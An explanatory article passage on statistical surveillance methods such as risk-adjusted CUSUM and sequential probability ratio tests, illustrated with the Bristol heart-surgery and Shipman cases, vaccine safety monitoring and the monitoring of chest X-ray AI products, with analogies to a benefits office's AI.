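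An alarm also doesn't identify who or what is at fault. The cause may be poor care after the operation or a risk factor that the score omits. Steiner and colleagues want an independent clinician to examine the deaths behind each alarm. They also point out that some risk factors depend on the surgeon's judgement, so a surgeon who rates patients as sicker than they are will always appear to do better than predicted. Handovers distort the figures too. When a trainee ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's. A benefits office that compares caseworkers would have the same problem if the caseworkers passed their hardest claims to a supervisor.

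### Bristol and Shipman

In the 1980s and early 1990s, too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. For the public inquiry that followed, *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999) brought together the available data to compare Bristol's results with those of other specialist centres.

British heart surgeons began keeping a national register of results in 1977. According to the Nuffield Trust (2017), its annual reports did not prevent the events at Bristol because they lacked risk adjustment, so people could dismiss a hospital's poor results as the effect of sicker patients. The register also missed some deaths.

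Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when a better method would have raised an alarm. They used three sets of past data:

- babies under one year old who had heart surgery at Bristol from 1984 to 1995
- patients aged 65 and over of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 people, from 1979 to 1997
- adults operated on by a team of heart surgeons in London

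A sequential probability ratio test adds up the same kind of weights as a CUSUM but has no floor at zero. It has an upper boundary for an alarm and a lower one for concluding that performance is acceptable. The boundaries depend on the error rates the analyst accepts. If the chances of a false alarm and of a missed problem are both 1%, the upper boundary is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and if both are 5%, it is about 2.9.

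The test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the 1991 register came out, using what Spiegelhalter and colleagues call "reasonable boundaries". For Shipman, it could have raised one in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison. The London surgeons showed no significant departure from expected results.

The Bristol date shows how much a test depends on the number of operations. The unit operated on only 14 babies under one in 1985–86. If each had a predicted risk of 20% and the true odds of death were double those predicted, the score would take about 95 operations on average to reach 4.6, or nearly seven years at that pace. People noticed much sooner. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Chronology of Key Events Relevant to and Including Expression of Concerns* lists a letter from October 1986 that placed the service "at the bottom of the league for quality".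 A chart would not have been the first warning, but it could have made it harder to keep blaming the results on sicker patients.

Hindsight helps even more in Shipman's case. An analyst in 1985 would not have known which data source and comparison to trust, and that choice moves the alarm by 12 years. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) calls the 1985 alarm date theoretical because nobody had data on death rates for individual family doctors. Shipman had already killed about 64 people by the end of that year, so even the earliest alarm would have come late.

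A test chosen to catch a known murderer may also flag many innocent doctors. The inquiry into Shipman's crimes therefore commissioned a study of 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve of them crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. A more sensitive version of the test, described in *Following Shipman*, flagged 33 doctors. At the same rates, among the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales at the time, the stricter version would have flagged about 290 innocent doctors and the more sensitive one about 860.

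Shipman was also an extreme case. Thomas reports in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* that about ten more of Shipman's patients died each year than expected in the early 1990s, and nearly 40 more in 1998. A doctor whose carelessness caused one extra death a year would be far harder to find. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using these charts for screening and following each alarm with a cautious investigation in several stages.

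A national surveillance system has monitored deaths in English hospitals since 2007. It grew out of the analyses for the Bristol inquiry and applies cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts to 122 diagnoses and procedures every month, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. Staff assess each alert before they send it to the hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals. The national regulator also hears of every alert, and *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes how it follows them up. An early alert helped trigger the investigation into Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

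The system's designers set the threshold so that each chart has less than a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months, according to *Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts* (2018). They need such a low rate because there are so many charts. If 130 trusts each had 122 charts, there would be almost 16,000, and a 0.1% rate would still produce about 16 false alarms a year. A fall in deaths after an alert is weak evidence that the alert saved lives, because a hospital will often improve by chance after an unusually bad run.

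### Weekly looks at a new vaccine

Vaccine safety surveillance has a planned end, which a CUSUM lacks. By the rule of three, a trial of 30,000 people in which nobody suffers a particular harm can rule out a risk above about one in 10,000. Rarer harms appear only when millions of people get the vaccine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several healthcare organisations therefore link vaccination records to later diagnoses in the Vaccine Safety Datalink. For new vaccines, analysts have checked a chosen list of diagnoses every week.

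Each week they compare the number of cases so far, c, with the number they would expect if the vaccine added no risk, μ. When c is higher than μ, they calculate

c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

This statistic belongs to the maximised sequential probability ratio test. It compares the expected rate with whichever higher rate best fits the data, so analysts don't have to guess in advance how large an increase might be. The encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* dates the method to 2011 and notes that it has an upper stopping boundary.

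The analysts choose an alarm threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm across all the weekly looks to 5%. Suppose the threshold is 3.5, which is about right if surveillance ends when the expected count reaches ten. If analysts expect four cases and find ten, the statistic is 3.2 and there is no alarm. An eleventh case would raise it to 4.1 and trigger an alarm. A single test at that point would have needed only nine cases, two fewer, because it would not have to allow for repeated looks.

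An alarm starts an investigation. Analysts check for coding errors, try a different comparison group and read patients' records. If the increase remains, they run a separate study. After an alarm about a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, further study confirmed that it caused about one more fever-related seizure per 2,300 doses than separate injections did. In January 2023, American agencies announced an alarm about strokes in people aged 65 and over after an updated COVID-19 booster. They left their advice unchanged while they checked other databases, which had not shown the same increase.

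The benefits office could monitor a new version of its AI like a new vaccine. Before the release, it would list the harms to watch for, such as wrongly stopped payments, and set an end date and an error limit. It would also keep the old version running on a random share of claims to estimate how many of these harms to expect. If an alarm went off, staff would re-examine the affected claims before anyone decided whether to withdraw the new version.

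### Adjusted charts for chest X-ray AI

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied a risk-adjusted CUSUM to AI systems that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. In this federated service, each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary figures. The researchers tested it with two commercial AI products on stored X-rays from two NHS trusts, 898 at one and 564 at the other, so no patient's care depended on the results. The research team included staff of Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

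FAMOS monitored the images, the AI's findings and how often human readers agreed with the AI. To monitor the findings, the researchers used early cases to estimate how likely the AI was to report each abnormality in a patient of a given age and sex. They then applied Steiner and colleagues' method, with a positive AI finding in place of a death. One chart was for detecting a doubling of the odds of a positive finding, and another was for detecting a halving. The researchers used simulations to set each chart's false alarm rate at about 5%.

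Most findings were stable at the first trust. One product began to report a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often. The other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. Neither supplier had updated its product during the study.

These four signals may mean very little. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts. If each product looked for 20 abnormalities, there would be 80 charts, and at a 5% false alarm rate about four would signal by chance.

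The image check has a similar weakness. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays (8.7%) as unusual, and most of those had real problems such as poor positioning. But the researchers derived the threshold from the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, so the check would flag a little under a tenth of almost any batch. It can help staff find images to retake, but the share it flags doesn't measure the batch's overall image quality.

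There are no such results for the second trust because the platform kept the raw monitoring data for 30 days and the researchers extracted them too late. Detecting a slow change can take many months, so a hospital with the same setting could receive an alarm after it had deleted the data needed to investigate it. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic archiving.

In the reader study, four readers at each of the two trusts reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months, and accepted or rejected the AI's findings. At the first trust, where experienced radiographers did the work in dedicated sessions, agreement with the AI did not change significantly. At the second, where junior doctors fitted the reviews around their clinical duties, estimated agreement rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session. The junior doctors may have been right to agree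 more often, or they may have stopped checking the findings. The study can't distinguish the two because nobody had established the right answer for each X-ray. No individual reader's chart crossed its limit.

### A stable positive rate can hide errors

Steiner and colleagues' chart counts deaths, which are bad outcomes, whereas the FAMOS chart counts the AI's positive findings, which may be correct. The FAMOS chart can therefore detect a change in the AI's output, but it can't show whether the AI has become less accurate.

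Suppose 100 of every 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, and the AI flags 100, of which 90 are correct. It makes 20 errors, ten missed cases and ten false positives. Later it still flags 100 but only 50 are correct, so it makes 100 errors. The chart shows no change because the positive rate is 10% both times, even though errors have increased fivefold. If a bad winter then doubles the number of pneumonia cases and the AI correctly flags most of them, the chart would probably signal a problem, because it adjusts for age and sex but not for the season.

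Like a drift detector, a chart of the positive rate would miss a fault that was present from the start. The chart is still worthwhile because it needs no outcome labels and can quickly reveal a broken data feed. A benefits office could chart its AI's refusal rate in the same way, adjusting for the type of claim. Whenever the chart signalled, the office would need to audit a sample of recent claims to check whether the refusals were wrong.

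### Estimating harm along a care pathway

*From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes measuring harm directly with P(harm), the probability that a patient's encounter with AI-assisted care leads to an outcome of at least a chosen severity within a chosen time. Each estimate applies to one workflow and one version of the model. Independent reviewers examine the cases, and analysts adjust for how ill the patients were.

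They name five pathways to monitor:

- disagreement between AI and clinicians about complex patients
- clinicians' over-reliance on AI
- loss of skill, or failure to acquire it
- bad advice from consumer AI about whether to seek care
- failures that many institutions share because they use the same supplier or underlying model

They describe the last as the least developed. The evidence for the others is also early. For example, they cite the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence for the loss of skill, but its results may have other explanations.

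P(harm) includes harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose reviewers find serious harm in 30 of 2,000 AI-assisted encounters, so P(harm) is 1.5%. If the rate for comparable encounters without AI is 1.4%, the AI may account for two of the 30 cases. If it is 2%, the AI may have prevented ten cases. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker accept that, without a valid comparison, P(harm) can't show how much harm AI causes.

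The proposal comes closer to monitoring cumulative risk than FAMOS does, because it starts from what happens to patients. A hospital could estimate total harm by multiplying P(harm) by the number of encounters, but it would still have to link encounters to find patients who suffer repeated small harms, each below the chosen severity. The paper, published in July 2026, describes how a pilot should work but reports no results from one. Both researchers declare ties to companies, and one co-founded two AI businesses.

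### Regulators' expectations and hospital practice

American and British regulators place most monitoring duties on the companies that make medical devices, including AI software. In the US, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how to monitor performance after release. A manufacturer can also get advance approval for specified updates if it states how it will test them.

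In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers of medical devices to collect and review data on how their devices perform in use. Manufacturers must normally report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency within 15 days, and sooner in the most serious cases.

Incident reports work best when someone can see that a device has failed. If an AI system starts missing slightly more tumours, each missed tumour may look like an ordinary difficult case and go unreported. American law also exempts certain decision-support tools from medical device rules if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, a check that applies to one output at a time.

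Hospitals have to do some of the monitoring themselves, but there is little evidence on how many do so continuously. In a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, about 65% of responding hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias. These figures could include hospitals that had checked only once, so the share monitoring continuously was probably lower.

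*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of the field. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but they contained little mature evidence from systems in routine care and no standard for when a change should lead to action. The paper cites a widely used American model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which performed poorly when independent researchers tested it. Luis and colleagues mention working programmes at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. The Mayo programme includes daily, weekly and annual checks. These programmes show that organisations with money and expertise can monitor their systems, but a small hospital might struggle to copy them.

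### When the predicted risk is wrong

Hospitals have advantages over benefits offices in monitoring cumulative risk. They keep detailed case records, some specialties have national registers of outcomes, and doctors are used to discussing deaths with colleagues. Death within 30 days is also easy to define, although treatment prompted by an AI warning can change the outcome that the hospital records. A benefits office usually has to audit a claim to learn whether the decision was wrong.

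Risk adjustment, however, depends on accurate risk predictions, and the model that makes them may itself have drifted. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of death for patients whose true risk is 10%. If the surgery then gets worse and the odds of death double, 18.2% of these patients will die. Because this is still below the predicted 20%, the chart's score tends to fall even though deaths have nearly doubled. A model that underestimates risk could instead lead the hospital to accuse a competent surgeon.

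Even without drift, a poorly chosen formula delays detection. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) simulated a doubling in the odds of death. Monitoring took an average of 177 patients to detect it with a simple formula that missed how risk factors interact, and 123 with a more flexible formula.

Retraining the risk model can hide the problem that the chart should detect. If surgery slowly becomes more dangerous, a model that the hospital refits every year will predict more deaths, much as aviation's yearly baselines rise when errors slowly increase. Steiner and colleagues criticise an earlier method for this reason. But if the model never changes, its predictions become too high as care improves. A hospital could keep a frozen model alongside the updated one and investigate when their predictions diverge. It should also compare both models'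 predictions with results from other hospitals, which a decline in its own surgery would not affect.

The danger is greatest when one AI system both recommends treatment and supplies the predicted risk. If it overstates how ill certain patients are, they may have operations they don't need, and the same overstated risk will make the resulting deaths look expected. AI scribes could also raise predicted risks by recording more existing illnesses than doctors used to, even though the patients are no sicker. The predicted risk should therefore come from a separate model, preferably one that uses facts the AI can't influence, such as age.

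It is also hard for the benefits office to decide what to adjust for. Suppose it gets 6% of claims from self-employed people wrong and 1% of all others. With 200 self-employed claimants among 1,000, it makes 12 errors on their claims and eight on the rest, for an overall rate of 2%. If 400 of the 1,000 are self-employed, it will make 30 errors. A chart adjusted for self-employment would raise no alarm, because 30 is the expected number.

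The adjusted chart is useful for judging whether the AI or a caseworker has got worse, and here neither has. But a patient's illness exists before the surgeon operates, whereas the office itself causes the higher error rate for self-employed people. If the office permanently treats the 6% as expected, it excuses a fault it could fix. It should use the adjusted chart to compare caseworkers and versions of the AI, count all 30 errors against its risk budget, and find out why the system handles self-employed people so badly.
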